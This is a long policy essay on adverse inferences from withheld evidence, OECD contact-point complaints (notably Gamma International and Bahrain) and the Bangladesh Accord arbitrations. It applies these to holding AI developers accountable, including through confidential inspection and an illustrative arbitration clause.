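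The award was worth about $2.4 million at the exchange rate of December 1949, so Britain accepted less than the original sum even before adjusting for 47 years of inflation. Britain got paid because it had a say over something Albania wanted, much as European regulators depend on a developer's wish to sell in Europe. The judgment probably helped by establishing a definite debt that Britain could cite and its two partners on the commission could recognise.

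### The rule in modern arbitration

Private arbitrators have a clearer rule than the judges in Corfu Channel had in 1949. The International Bar Association's *IBA Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration* (2020) apply when the parties agree to them or the arbitrators adopt them. Arbitrators may infer that a document would be adverse to a party's interests if the party fails "without satisfactory explanation" to produce it after they order it to, or after the other side requests the document and the party does not object in time. A similar rule covers testimony and other evidence.

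Before drawing such an inference, arbitrators usually want to be satisfied that:

- the request identified a document, or a narrow category of documents, that mattered to the outcome
- the other party probably has it
- that party had a chance to object and gave no good reason for withholding it
- the side asking for the inference has produced the evidence it has itself, and that evidence points the same way
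- the inference fits the other evidence and what the missing document would probably contain

The last two conditions, which come mainly from arbitrators' practice rather than the text of the rules, keep the inference narrow. If a developer withholds its monitoring system's alert log, a panel might infer that the system raised an alert, but it could not infer that managers ordered the attack.

Good reasons for withholding a document include legal privilege, an unreasonable burden, and a reasonable likelihood that the document has been lost or destroyed. Commercial or technical secrecy also counts if the arbitrators find it compelling, and so does a government's decision to classify the material. An AI developer could raise several of these objections in almost any dispute.

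The rules offer ways to examine secret material without publishing it. Arbitrators can set confidentiality terms. In exceptional cases they can appoint an independent expert, bound to secrecy, to read a disputed document in their place and report on whether the objection to disclosing it is justified. They can also appoint an expert to investigate a technical question, and that expert can ask to inspect a party's machinery and systems. If the party refuses an appropriate request, the expert must record the refusal and describe how it affected the findings.

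The Court had used a similar arrangement in the Corfu case. Some of the equipment on the damaged destroyers was secret, so the International Court of Justice's order of 19 November 1949 in *Corfu Channel* (1949) required both valuation experts to promise not to reveal any secrets they learned. If the Court had offered a year earlier to let an officer bound by the same promise read XCU, British officials would have had no reason to worry about leaks by particular judges.

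In 1949 the Court condemned the British minesweeping and rejected the argument that Britain had to secure the mines before they disappeared. The judges thought that a right to seize evidence abroad would in practice belong to the most powerful states. Yet they relied on the mines that the operation had found. Arbitrators may exclude illegally obtained evidence, so a victim who breaks into a developer's servers to copy its logs should not count on the same treatment.

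### How much a refusal proves

A refusal is informative only if parties with something to hide refuse more often than parties with nothing to hide. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a developer knew of a dangerous fault before release, and asks for its records. The developer would refuse 90 percent of the time if it knew, and 40 percent of the time if it didn't, to protect trade secrets.

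In 1,000 such disputes, the developer knew in 300 and refuses in 270 of those. It did not know in the other 700 and refuses in 280 of them. Developers that knew therefore account for 270 of the 550 refusals, so a refusal should raise the panel's estimate from 30 to 49 percent. If the panel's standard of proof is "more likely than not", the claim still narrowly fails.

Now suppose the panel offers confidential inspection. A reviewer whom both sides accept reads the records on the developer's own computers, takes no copies and answers one agreed question. A developer with nothing damaging in its records has less reason to object, so suppose it would refuse only 10 percent of the time. Then 70 developers that did not know would refuse, along with the same 270 that knew. A refusal now raises the probability that the developer knew to 270 out of 340, or 79 percent.

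| Situation | Refuses if it knew | Refuses if it did not know | Probability it knew, after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 90% | 40% | 49% |
| Confidential inspection | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| Confidential inspection, which also persuades some developers that knew | 70% | 10% | 75% |
| Home state forbids disclosure | 100% | 100% | 30% |

Secure access makes refusal more informative because it removes the innocent reasons for refusing. It also makes refusal rarer, so in this example the panel gets the records in 660 of the 1,000 disputes instead of 450. When a government forbids disclosure, the panel learns nothing about the developer from its refusal and should ask the government directly.

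The starting probability matters as much as the refusal rates. If the panel had begun with a 5 percent suspicion, a refusal to allow confidential inspection would have raised it only to 32 percent, so arbitrators have good reason to insist on other evidence first. Navies also routinely keep operational orders secret, whether or not they are embarrassing, which helps to justify the Court's caution over XCU. The judges' offer to read the orders privately should have made Britain's refusal somewhat more suspicious, though less so if Britain had real reason to fear a leak.

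In a real dispute, nobody will know these percentages precisely. A panel can still ask the developer what it fears from disclosure and offer protection against that harm. A company worried about competitors may accept a reviewer with no ties to the industry, while one worried about lawsuits may want a promise that the reviewer will not testify elsewhere. If the developer turns down every reasonable arrangement, few innocent explanations remain. Investigators have much less need to infer anything if the developer lets them read the evidence and only removes details from the published report, as OpenAI did with METR.

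### When silence implies the worst

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, an audience should read silence as the worst possible news. Suppose everyone knows that a developer has measured how often its model misbehaves, and that the rate is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 percent, each equally likely. The developer can publish the result or stay silent, but it cannot lie, because anyone can verify what it publishes.

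If every developer stayed silent, customers would assume the average, 3 percent. Developers with results of 1 or 2 percent would then publish, to look better than average. The silent developers would now be those at 3, 4 and 5 percent, and customers would assume their average, 4 percent, so the developer at 3 percent would publish too. That would leave 4 and 5 percent, with an average of 4.5, so the developer at 4 percent would publish. Only the developer at 5 percent would have no reason to publish, so customers could work out its result from its silence.

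This reasoning fails if publishing would also harm the developer in some other way. Suppose it would expose a trade secret, and that a developer would accept looking up to 1.2 percentage points worse to protect that secret. Developers at 1 and 2 percent still publish, but those at 3, 4 and 5 percent do not. Customers should then assume that silent developers average about 4 percent, and cannot tell the mediocre ones from the worst.

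Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the chain also breaks if the developer may have no evidence. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test, their models are average, and outsiders cannot tell who they are. Developers at 4 and 5 percent can now stay silent and pass for ones that never tested. Outsiders will infer that silent developers average about 3.4 percent, so these two look better than if they had published. A developer at 3 percent would look worse by staying silent, and so still publishes.

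These two failures correspond to common objections in arbitration, that a document is commercially secret or that it does not exist. An AI body can weaken both objections. Confidential inspection makes disclosure less commercially risky, and compulsory logging, with hashes held by an outside custodian, makes it harder to claim that there are no records.

### Whether the inference is fair

Many legal systems limit what a court may conclude from an accused person's silence, and critics can make a similar argument for developers. A company may withhold records because they would expose a security flaw, or because it does not trust the panel, and may be unable to explain this without causing the harm it fears. The inference also lets a body that cannot compel evidence press for it by threatening to assume the worst. Zoričić's objection applies too, since an inexperienced party may look guilty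 only because it handled the dispute badly.

The reply is that ignoring a refusal is unfair to the victim, because when the victim has the burden of proof and the developer has all the records, the developer can win by withholding them. The victim can do nothing about this, but the developer can defeat the inference at any time by letting a neutral expert examine the records. The inference also doesn't have to be a punishment. In the example, an ordinary refusal raised the panel's estimate from 30 to 49 percent, and a panel that raised it further would be treating secrecy as an offence.

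This reply is convincing when the developer has accepted a duty to produce evidence, as Russia had towards the European Court of Human Rights when it withheld information about MH17. It is much weaker when a self-appointed panel questions a company that never agreed to answer. Companies with nothing to hide routinely ignore such questions, so the panel can infer very little from silence. It can still publish what it asked for, what protection it offered and what the company answered.

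## The OECD complaint against the surveillance software firm Gamma International

National contact points are government offices that hear complaints under the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, a set of voluntary principles on human rights, employment, the environment and other matters. The guidelines come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. Contact points regularly question companies that never agreed to answer them. They can consider what a company did abroad, but they cannot compel evidence or impose penalties.

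In 2013 five campaign groups complained to Britain's OECD contact point that Gamma International, a British company, had supplied spyware that Bahrain used against democracy activists. The contact point criticised Gamma's policies and its behaviour during the case, but could not establish that Gamma had made the sale.

The office didn't need Gamma's consent to judge it, because the duty to have a complaints procedure falls on governments. Every government that adopts the guidelines must set up a contact point, and 46 had adopted them by 2016, according to Amnesty International UK's *Obstacle Course* (2016), a critical study of the British office. According to Accountability Toolkit's *NCP Complaint Pathfinder*, people harmed by a company may be able to complain if it operates or has its headquarters in one of these countries. The office's conclusions are advisory, unlike the arbitration awards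 that clothing brands agreed to obey under the Bangladesh Accord.

### How a complaint proceeds

The office makes an initial assessment of whether the complaint deserves further work, considering who is complaining, what evidence they offer, and whether a court or regulator is already dealing with the matter. Accepting a complaint does not mean the company did anything wrong. The office then offers mediation, and if the two sides settle, the British office reports their agreement without ruling on the complaint.

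If the two sides don't settle, the British office examines the complaint. It can ask both sides for more information and consult other departments, embassies and independent experts. In exceptional cases it may visit the site, after trying to agree terms with both sides. It publishes its conclusions in a final statement, with recommendations if the company fell short. Later, it asks both sides what has changed and publishes a follow-up.

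### What the complainants alleged

Privacy International and four other groups filed their complaint on 1 February 2013. According to the initial assessment (UK National Contact Point, 2013), they said that Gamma had supplied Bahrain with software that could record activists' private conversations and copy their correspondence and address books. The groups said that Bahraini security forces had then detained some of these activists and tortured some of the detainees. They argued that Gamma knew or should have known of the risk, and that it could have made the software useless by withdrawing support, because the software needed regular updates to evade security products.

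The complainants' best evidence was a copy of the malware. Activists, including a member of one of the complainant groups, had received it in April and May 2012, and another member of that group analysed it. Its features resembled those Gamma advertised, and it contained links to trade names and websites registered to Gamma. The server behind it still seemed to be receiving updates, which the analysts thought probably came from Gamma.

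The evidence of how Bahrain had used the software was weaker. The groups did not appear to have direct links to the detained activists whose cases they described, and they could not prove that the software had led the security forces to any particular person.

### What Gamma would not say

Gamma answered through its lawyers that it sold the product only to the police and security forces of sovereign states. It said its contracts required it to keep these customers' identities secret, so it would neither confirm nor deny that Bahrain was one of them. It said it would not supply the product where it believed a government would use it to repress civil rights. But it thought a ban on sales to every country with a criticised human rights record would be impractical, and pointed out that the British government cooperated with such countries on crime and security. Gamma also said that no customer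 would buy a surveillance system that the supplier could shut down remotely.

Gamma said it wanted to engage with the contact point, but that its lawyers had advised it to limit contact with the complainants, who were pursuing it through other legal routes. British officials had told Gamma in August 2012 that some of its products needed an export licence, a view that Gamma disputed. Privacy International was suing the tax and customs authority, which enforces those licences, for refusing to say whether it was investigating Gamma. The contact point accepted the complaint anyway in June 2013.

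Both sides agreed to mediation and met once, in September 2013. According to OECD Watch, an international network of campaign groups that tracks these complaints, Gamma sent an outside lawyer who had no authority to make decisions and did not know the technology. The lawyer wanted only to arrange more meetings, although the complainants wanted to discuss the substance of the complaint. OECD Watch also faults the office's preparation, since the two sides had not agreed on an agenda and the complainants did not know in advance who would represent Gamma. After some weeks of letters, the mediator reported in December that mediation had failed.

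### Which allegations the office upheld

The final statement is dated December 2014. OECD's *Supplying of surveillance equipment in Bahrain* lists the provisions that the office found Gamma had not followed. They cover having a human rights policy, checking for risks, encouraging business partners to behave responsibly, cooperating in remedies, and the general duty to respect human rights. The list leaves out four other paragraphs the complainants cited, which cover causing, contributing to or failing to prevent harm.

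| Question | What the office had to go on | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Did Gamma have an adequate policy and check for risks? | Gamma's own replies and a draft policy it had not adopted | No |
| Did Gamma cooperate in efforts to provide a remedy? | Its conduct during the complaint | No |
| Was the malware Gamma's product? | A technical analysis that Gamma did not challenge | "Reasonably certain" |
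| Did Gamma supply it to Bahrain? | Circumstantial evidence, and no answer from Gamma | Not verified |
| Did Gamma cause, contribute to or fail to prevent the abuses? | Depended largely on the alleged sale | Not upheld |

The office could judge Gamma's policies because Gamma had described them. In 2013, Gamma said it was still unsure whether it could carry out a human rights policy, which came close to admitting that it had none in force. The office could also judge Gamma's conduct in the case because it had seen it firsthand. But if the sale happened, it was recorded in Gamma's files and Bahrain's, and the office had no access to either.

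The office had called the complainants' account of the abuses "a strong circumstantial case". Amnesty International UK points out that neither the OECD's nor the British procedures specify how much evidence a finding requires. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the evidence of a sale narrowly missed the office's standard or fell well short of it.

The office's treatment of the security company G4S a few months later suggests how much it mattered that the office could not establish a sale by Gamma. G4S refused mediation over equipment it supplied to Israeli checkpoints and prisons, saying it was legally bound to keep relevant information confidential. The office could still establish the business relationship, and it found that G4S had not done enough about the harm connected with it. The provision behind this finding was one of the four on harm that the office had not upheld against Gamma.

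The office had met the same difficulty in 2010, when a complaint alleged that three companies had refused to name their agents when applying for government-backed export finance. OECD Watch reports that the office ruled that commercial confidentiality did not excuse such a refusal, but could not verify that the companies had refused. A conditional ruling like this at least settles the rule for the next case, so that only the facts need to be proved if better evidence appears.

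### Whether Gamma's silence should have counted for more

The office did not treat Gamma's refusal to answer as evidence that the sale took place. Gamma's stated policy of keeping every customer secret supports that caution, since Gamma would have refused whether or not it had made the sale.

But the managing director of Gamma International GmbH, another branch of the group, had told journalists that the company had not sold the product to Bahrain. He suggested that the activists might have received a stolen demonstration version. Since the group had denied the sale to the press, contractual secrecy is a weaker explanation for its refusal to repeat the denial, with evidence, to a government office. The stolen-copy explanation is also hard to reconcile with a server that was still getting updates, if the analysts were right about where the updates came from. Gamma's worry about parallel legal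 action casts further doubt on the denial, since a company that had exported nothing to Bahrain would have had less to fear from saying so.

These points probably justified a stronger suspicion than the office expressed, though perhaps not a finding. The office could have offered a confidential inspection of Gamma's customer list, solely to check whether Bahrain was on it. Instead, during the initial assessment, it shared every document with both sides. This was fair, but it left Gamma with no way to answer privately, which Gamma could use as an excuse not to answer.

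Privacy International (2015) welcomed the findings but thought a more active investigation would quickly have confirmed the sale. This may be too optimistic, because the contact point could not demand Gamma's records. Another part of the British government had the compulsory powers the case needed, since it could investigate unlicensed exports under the criminal law, but the contact point had no access to its work.

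### Non-cooperation as a breach

The office would not infer a sale from Gamma's silence, but it criticised the company for that silence. It called Gamma's engagement unsatisfactory and wrote that the company had raised obstacles while withholding the information needed to assess them. It said this conduct "does not have the appearance or practical effect of acting in good faith". The office could judge this without seeing any files, as the European Court could when it ruled on Russia's obstruction over MH17.

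The finding that Gamma had failed to cooperate in providing a remedy is more open to dispute. The guidelines ask companies to cooperate "where they identify that they have caused or contributed to" harm, and the office had not established that Gamma had done either. Gamma could have argued that it had no remedy to provide until someone proved the sale. A rule requiring companies to answer the office's questions would have avoided this problem.

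Gamma objected on different grounds, saying that the draft's criticism of its engagement was unfair given the legal risks it faced. It asked the office's steering board, which includes officials and outside members, to review the draft. The board can correct procedural errors but cannot substitute its own conclusions, and it refused because Gamma had identified no such error. The office generally does not publish a statement until a review ends, so even a hopeless request can delay publication. It published the Gamma statement on 26 February 2015, more than two years after the complaint.

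### The leak and the follow-up

In August 2014, after the office had drafted its final statement, Bahrain Watch reported on files leaked from Gamma. The files appeared to show Gamma communicating with a Bahraini customer between 2010 and 2012. If they were genuine, Gamma had been dealing with Bahrain during the unrest of 2011, as the complaint alleged.

The office was told about the leak when it checked on progress a year after the final statement. The UK National Contact Point's *Follow up statement after recommendations in complaint from Privacy International* (2016) describes the new material but contains no finding on whether it proved a sale. Follow-ups check whether a company has carried out the recommendations, and nobody seems to have treated this one as a chance to reopen the facts. Bodies that cannot compel evidence should expect some of the best evidence to arrive late, through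 leaks or court cases, and their rules could let either side ask for a disputed finding to be reconsidered.

The office had recommended that Gamma consider international evidence and government advice when checking customers, join industry good-practice schemes, communicate more openly, and cooperate with official remedies for people harmed by misuse of its products. Gamma did not reply to the request for an update. The office concluded that Gamma had made "no progress (or effort)" and that its failure to engage was a choice, not an unavoidable result of its business. It also warned Gamma to expect more complaints and "negative assumptions from stakeholders". By then the warning could have little effect, because the office understood that the British company had stopped actively trading in 2013, although the wider Gamma group also received a copy. Two criminal complaints by Privacy International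 were still with the National Crime Agency.

The groups had filed a parallel complaint in Germany against Trovicor, an unrelated surveillance company. OECD Watch reports that the German contact point offered to mediate about Trovicor's management system but not about its alleged role in Bahrain, an allegation it considered unsubstantiated. The complainants refused the offer, and the case ended in May 2014. The German contact point separated the company's policies from a disputed sale, much as the British one had, but did so before any examination.

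### How often complaints lead to a remedy

Amnesty International UK examined 25 human rights complaints made to the British office after 2011. The office rejected or passed to another country about two-thirds of them. Of the seven it accepted at least in part, by February 2016 two had ended in agreement, three had ended in findings of some breach, and two still had no final statement.

The agreements were substantial. Nine months after the environmental group WWF complained, the oil company SOCO promised to end its operations in Virunga National Park, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, within about 30 days. Formula One, which held a Grand Prix in Bahrain each year, agreed to introduce checks on how its races affect human rights in host countries. OECD's *Human rights abuses in Bahrain* records that Formula One settled after two mediation meetings. Neither company could deny being in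 the country concerned, whereas the Gamma case never got past the question of whether Gamma had dealt with Bahrain.

Success rates for the whole complaint system depend heavily on what one counts. OECD Watch calculated in 2015 that only about 14 percent of 250 complaints from communities and campaign groups had brought some measure of remedy. The OECD's own figures for 2011 to 2015 showed agreement in about half of the complaints that contact points accepted. Those figures exclude rejected complaints and count an agreement as a success whether or not it improved anyone's life, so the lower figure is the better guide for someone deciding whether to complain.

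Amnesty mainly criticizes the British office for demanding too much evidence too early. The campaign group Reprieve complained that a cable operated by the telecoms company BT connected American bases in Britain and Djibouti and helped the United States carry out drone strikes in Yemen. The office rejected the complaint because Reprieve could not show that the strikes depended on the cable. Reprieve replied that only BT had that information and that BT would not release it. Amnesty contrasts this with the Gamma case, where the office accepted technical and circumstantial evidence, and recommends that approach for future complaints.

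Reprieve also questioned the contact point's independence. BT's former chief executive became trade minister in the department that housed the contact point less than two months before the contact point decided the case. Amnesty found such suspicions of bias hard to verify, but a business ministry is poorly suited to house an office that judges businesses.

The system's defenders reasonably respond to the low success rate by pointing out that most complainants have no court that would hear them, and that a company cannot block a contact point's procedure by withholding consent. Without that procedure, there would have been no official finding on Gamma.

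### When refusal costs a company something

Under a policy announced in 2014, Canada can withdraw diplomatic trade support from companies that refuse to take part in its contact point's procedure. The contact point applied this policy in 2015 to China Gold International Resources, a Vancouver company whose largest shareholder is a Chinese state enterprise, after the company failed to respond to a complaint about a mine in Tibet. It announced that officials would consider this failure to respond if the company applied for enhanced trade support or export finance.

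Like the EU's fines for withholding information about an AI model, this penalty can be imposed for refusal alone. It would have suited the Gamma case, where refusal was the easiest fact for the office to establish. But it affects only companies that want the government's help. A leading AI developer has little use for a trade mission and would probably care more about losing public contracts.

### What a complaint about AI could achieve

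Under the guidelines, which governments revised in 2023, companies should now check for and deal with harms related to science, technology and innovation, as OECD (2026) explains in its guidance on responsible AI. That guidance covers suppliers, developers and users of AI systems, and sets out six steps, from adopting a policy to helping provide a remedy when harm occurs. Both the guidance and the guidelines are voluntary.

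OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticises the OECD's guidance for not listing AI's many possible harms and for saying too little about use by repressive governments, the central issue in the Gamma case. It still advises groups to cite the guidance in complaints, which is sensible because the six steps give a contact point a detailed standard for judging a developer's policies, the part of a case it can decide most reliably. The guidance also discusses suspending an AI system temporarily or permanently. Gamma could argue that nobody would buy spyware with a remote off switch, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can already cut off a customer, and a contact point could ask why it had not.

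Complaints usually go to the contact point in the country where the harm occurred. If an American developer's AI agent damaged records at a hospital in Lisbon, Portugal's contact point would normally take the lead and could ask its American counterpart for help. The American contact point, in the State Department, has traditionally offered mediation without ruling on whether a company broke the guidelines. A finding against an American developer is therefore more likely to come from a foreign office with less access to the company.

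China has not adopted the guidelines and has no contact point, so complaints about a Chinese company have to go through its foreign operations or business partners. In 2021, for example, Switzerland's contact point accepted part of a complaint about the bank UBS's financial links to Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras. Someone harmed by DeepSeek's chatbot in Italy could try complaining directly to the Italian contact point, but DeepSeek could reply, as it did to Italy's data protection authority, that it does not operate there.

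## The Bangladesh Accord and arbitration that companies agreed to in advance

Britain's contact point could judge Gamma without its consent, but could only advise it. Under the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, clothing brands agreed to arbitration before any dispute arose, so trade unions could then seek binding decisions against them. More than 200 companies from over 20 countries signed, and no single regulator had authority over them all.

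### What the brands promised

On 23 April 2013 a municipal official ordered the closure of Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, because cracks had appeared in its concrete columns. Managers of the garment factories upstairs called their workers in the next morning anyway, and the building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. About three weeks later the first brands signed the Accord with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. According to *The Bangladesh Accord* (Dunning, 2018), the signature of H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothes, was the tipping point. Dunning later sat as an arbitrator in both cases under the Accord.

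The Accord is a contract under which brands paid for a safety programme in proportion to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 each. An independent safety inspector directed inspections of their suppliers' factories and set out the repairs each factory needed, with deadlines, in a public plan. Article 12 obliged the brands to make their suppliers do this work, and Article 22 obliged them to agree prices and terms that let the suppliers afford the repairs. If a factory still refused, the brands had to stop buying from it.

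By April 2018 the inspectors had recorded 134,489 hazards, and factories had on average fixed or reported fixing 84 percent of them. The plans also made disputes easier to judge. An engineer had already said that a particular building needed fire doors by a particular date, so a tribunal would not have to decide what a safe factory is.

### A tied vote and a defective clause

Under Article 5, a dispute went first to a steering committee of three company and three union representatives, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. The committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to "a final and binding arbitration process".

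The unions accused two brands of breaking Articles 12 and 22 of the Accord. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017) describes how the committee handled the complaints. For each one, a company representative and a union representative investigated together, met the brand and read what it supplied. They agreed on some facts, including that one brand had no systematic way of managing repairs until early 2016. But the committee could not agree whether either brand had broken the Accord. On the second complaint, the minutes record all three company members voting one way and all three union members the other, and the chair did not break the tie.

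The unions began arbitration against the first brand on 8 July 2016 and against the second on 11 October. They asked for a declaration that the brands had broken the Accord, money for repairs to be held in escrow, and hazard pay for workers. Both brands denied any breach and argued that the claims were inadmissible because a tied committee vote was not a decision that could be appealed.

The three arbitrators rejected the brands' reading in September 2017. Wolters Kluwer's *A Model for Business and Human Rights through International Arbitration* quotes their reasoning that it would have required a union representative to "cross the floor" and vote against the unions' own complaint to get it to arbitration. In their view, the signatories could not have meant to give an appeal to a party that lost the vote but deny one to a party that tied. They also held that they could make their own findings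 of fact. Anyone drafting an AI agreement with a similar committee of developers and critics should expect ties and specify what happens after one.

Article 5 also failed to say who would appoint an arbitrator if the parties disagreed, which country's law applied, or where the arbitration had its seat, meaning the place whose courts supervise it and can annul the result. It named the wrong document for the procedure, a model statute meant for legislatures. Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* criticised the clause in 2013 but predicted that "the parties will muddle through".

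They did, because the brands cooperated. Each brand accepted a standard set of arbitration rules from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, "for the purposes of the current dispute only". The two sides then chose The Hague as the seat and asked the Permanent Court of Arbitration to administer both cases. The court is an intergovernmental organisation that provides staff and facilities for arbitrators, and its secretary-general can appoint them, but it does not decide cases itself. Even with this cooperation, the unions waited almost seven months after their first claim for a complete tribunal. The brands therefore had to consent a second time before their advance consent was workable, and a more hostile company could have refused and fought over the clause in court.

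### What the public could learn

The unions wanted the arbitrators to publish the brands' names, the written arguments and the transcripts, with exceptions for business secrets. The brands wanted to keep even the existence of the cases secret. *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) explains that the arbitrators looked to the Accord itself, which made factory inspections public but kept confidential which brand bought from which factory. The arbitrators allowed publication of basic information and redacted decisions, but not the brands' names, and decided that hearings would be closed.

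The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 4* (2017) gave a party 21 days after each decision to propose redactions and the other side 14 days to object. If they still disagreed, the arbitrators decided. This is better than METR's arrangement with Anthropic in October 2026, which let Anthropic veto publication. An AI developer could accept the same redaction procedure in its access terms without agreeing to arbitrate anything else.

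Even after the order, the public knew very little about the two companies. A shopper who wanted to avoid a brand with dangerous suppliers could not find out which brands the unions had accused.

### Two settlements and no ruling on the merits

On 7 November 2017 the arbitrators ordered the parties to produce documents by 21 November. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018) records that the first brand and the unions suspended their case, including all deadlines for producing documents, on 23 November and settled on 15 December. The arbitrators issued another order about documents in the second case on 10 January 2018, and that case settled eight days later. The timing suggests the prospect of disclosure encouraged the brands to settle, though a hearing due in March may have mattered just as much.

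The second brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). Of this, $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories, an average of at most about $13,000 each, and $300,000 went to a fund for the unions' work in supply chains. The amount of the first settlement is not public. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* (2017) mentions only "substantial funds" for repairs. The arbitrators closed the cases in July 2018, after both brands had met their settlement terms.

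IndustriALL, a claimant, credits the second case with speeding up repairs. When the unions filed it, none of the brand's known suppliers had finished the required work. One factory went from about 50 percent complete to more than 90 percent in the following year, but many others stayed near 50 percent, well below the programme average.

The cases are good evidence that a binding clause can bring companies to a settlement. They don't show whether a brand would have obeyed an award against it, because the arbitrators never ruled on whether either brand had broken the Accord, and no court had to enforce anything. Neither brand ignored the proceedings, so the arbitrators also never had to decide what to infer from a company's silence.

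The two cases also show that a claimant needs money and free or discounted legal services, none of which victims of an AI incident could count on. The unions paid €150,000 in initial deposits for the two cases, and the law firm Covington & Burling represented them free of charge. Levine and Ambast write that the arbitrators also worked at discounted rates.

### How later agreements changed the procedure

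The 2018 Accord fixed most of the clause's defects by naming the UNCITRAL rules, a seat in The Hague, the Permanent Court of Arbitration as administrator and Dutch law. In 2021 a successor, the International Accord, added an optional, streamlined form of arbitration, according to its *Agreement on new, expanded Accord*. The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord* (2021) reports that the committee was to write a new disputes procedure and would use the 2013 procedure until the new one was ready.

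The International Accord (2023) has since drawn on the two cases to publish arbitration rules for agreements of this kind. In the introduction, it gives speed as a main reason for the rules, because workers remain in danger while a dispute is being argued. It also acknowledges that companies worry about their business secrets and reputations.

Levine and Ambast argue that the arbitrations did not deter companies, since more than 180 brands signed the 2018 version within months. (Levine had been the tribunal's secretary.) The number of signatories fell at first, from 220 to a little over 190, and lawyers for brands warned clients to take note of the ruling on admissibility before signing. But by September 2026 the International Accord had 300 signatories, the most so far, and covered Pakistan as well as Bangladesh. If binding arbitration deters companies, it did not deter enough of them to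 stop the agreement from growing.

### Why an arbitration award binds

If the unions had won a $2 million award against a brand based in Germany, they could have collected it as follows.

The brand first consented by signing a contract that sent disputes to arbitration. If it then sued in an ordinary court in a member state of the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty with more than 170 members, the judge would normally have to refer the parties to arbitration.

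The arbitrators get their authority from the same contract. If the brand refused to choose an arbitrator, the appointing authority would choose one for it. If the brand failed to appear, the UNCITRAL rules would let the arbitrators continue and decide on the evidence they had. Their award would bind the brand because it had promised to accept the result.

If the brand did not pay, the unions would take the award and the arbitration agreement to a German court. The court would have to recognise the award unless one of the convention's grounds for refusal applied:

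- a party lacked legal capacity, or the arbitration agreement was invalid
- the losing party had no proper notice or could not present its case
- the award decided matters outside the agreement
- the choice of arbitrators or the procedure departed from what the parties had agreed
- the award is not yet binding, or a court at the seat has annulled or suspended it
- the enforcing country's law does not allow arbitration of that subject
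- enforcement would violate that country's public policy

The brand would have to prove one of the first five, while the court could raise the last two itself. An error of fact or law is not on the list, so the brand could not ask for a retrial. Once the court had recognised the award, it could order the brand's bank accounts seized, as for any other debt.

The gaps in Article 5 mattered partly because the losing party can use a vague clause to contest enforcement on the first or fourth ground, even after a fair hearing.

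The convention suits disputes with AI developers because the United States, China and every EU country belong to it. European regulators cannot enforce their fines abroad, as the Clearview case showed, but an American court would normally have to enforce a Dutch arbitration award against a Californian company if the winner applied within three years. The United States and China apply the convention only to disputes that are commercial under their own law, so the contract should also state that the parties accept that their relationship is commercial.

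### Who and what stays outside

Agreed arbitration binds only the companies that consent to it, and most large American brands refused to sign the Accord. Dunning attributes this to fear of lawsuits at home, where lawyers can readily bring class actions and a brand that took on duties towards its suppliers' workers might face claims over the next disaster. Many of these brands joined a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had weaker duties and no arbitration. This is an awkward precedent for AI, since many of the leading developers are American and the commitments that developers made at the White House in September 2026 are only voluntary.

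The factory owners had not signed either, although the whole programme took place in their buildings. When the brands renewed the Accord in 2018, the owners and the Bangladeshi government resisted, and a challenge in Bangladesh's High Court threatened to end the Accord's work in the country. A contract between foreigners does not protect inspectors from the courts of the country where they work.

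Arbitrators also have little power to get evidence from anyone who is not a party to the arbitration. They could order the brands to produce documents, but not a bank or a factory owner. In an AI case, they could not order an outside cloud company to hand over its records. A court in the country where the arbitration is legally based might help with a witness there, but American courts do not collect evidence for private panels abroad, as Luxshare found.

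Arbitrators also cannot decide some public questions. They can decide whether a developer kept its promise to report incidents, but they cannot convict it of a crime or fine it under the EU's AI Act. National law can override their orders too. If an award required a developer to send a model's weights to an expert in The Hague but American export rules forbade it, an American court would very probably refuse to enforce that part of the award on public policy grounds.

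### The Hague Rules

The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration, a set of procedures that parties can adopt in a contract, now offer answers to several of the Accord's problems. A private working group published them in December 2019, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Launch of the Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration*. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration* describes them as the UNCITRAL rules adapted for human rights disputes.

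The changes also matter for AI. Hearings and main documents are public unless the arbitrators find a reason to protect them, the opposite of the approach in the Accord cases. If the parties fail to appoint arbitrators, the secretary-general of the Permanent Court of Arbitration does so. Parties can ask for an emergency arbitrator before the full tribunal exists, which would help to stop a developer from deleting logs. The rules also treat disputes under them as commercial under the New York Convention. Like any arbitration rules, they apply only if both sides accept them.

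### An illustrative clause for a developer's safety commitment

There is no well-known proposal for arbitrators to enforce AI developers' safety commitments, though someone may have published one. Writing on AI and arbitration mostly concerns ordinary commercial disputes. O'Neill (2026), in *AI-driven disputes and the limits of traditional arbitral frameworks*, argues that questions about how reliable an AI system is, and what its seller said about it, are hard to resolve under existing procedures. The closest templates for a safety clause come from labour rights. In 2020, the Worker Rights Consortium's *Four Major Civil Society Groups Release Dispute Resolution System* announced model arbitration clauses for agreements between brands and workers' advocates.

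The following clause is an illustration, and no one has proposed it. It would be part of a contract between several developers and a foundation set up by hospitals, consumer groups and other users of AI.

> 1. *Duties.* The developer will keep complete logs of its AI agents for twelve months. If an agent takes control of a computer system without permission, the developer will tell the system's owner within 72 hours of discovering this. It will stop tests of that kind until the independent inspector confirms in writing that the developer has corrected the cause.
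> 2. *Claims.* The foundation, or the owner of an affected system, may take a dispute about these duties to arbitration under the Hague Rules, with its seat in The Hague and under Dutch law.
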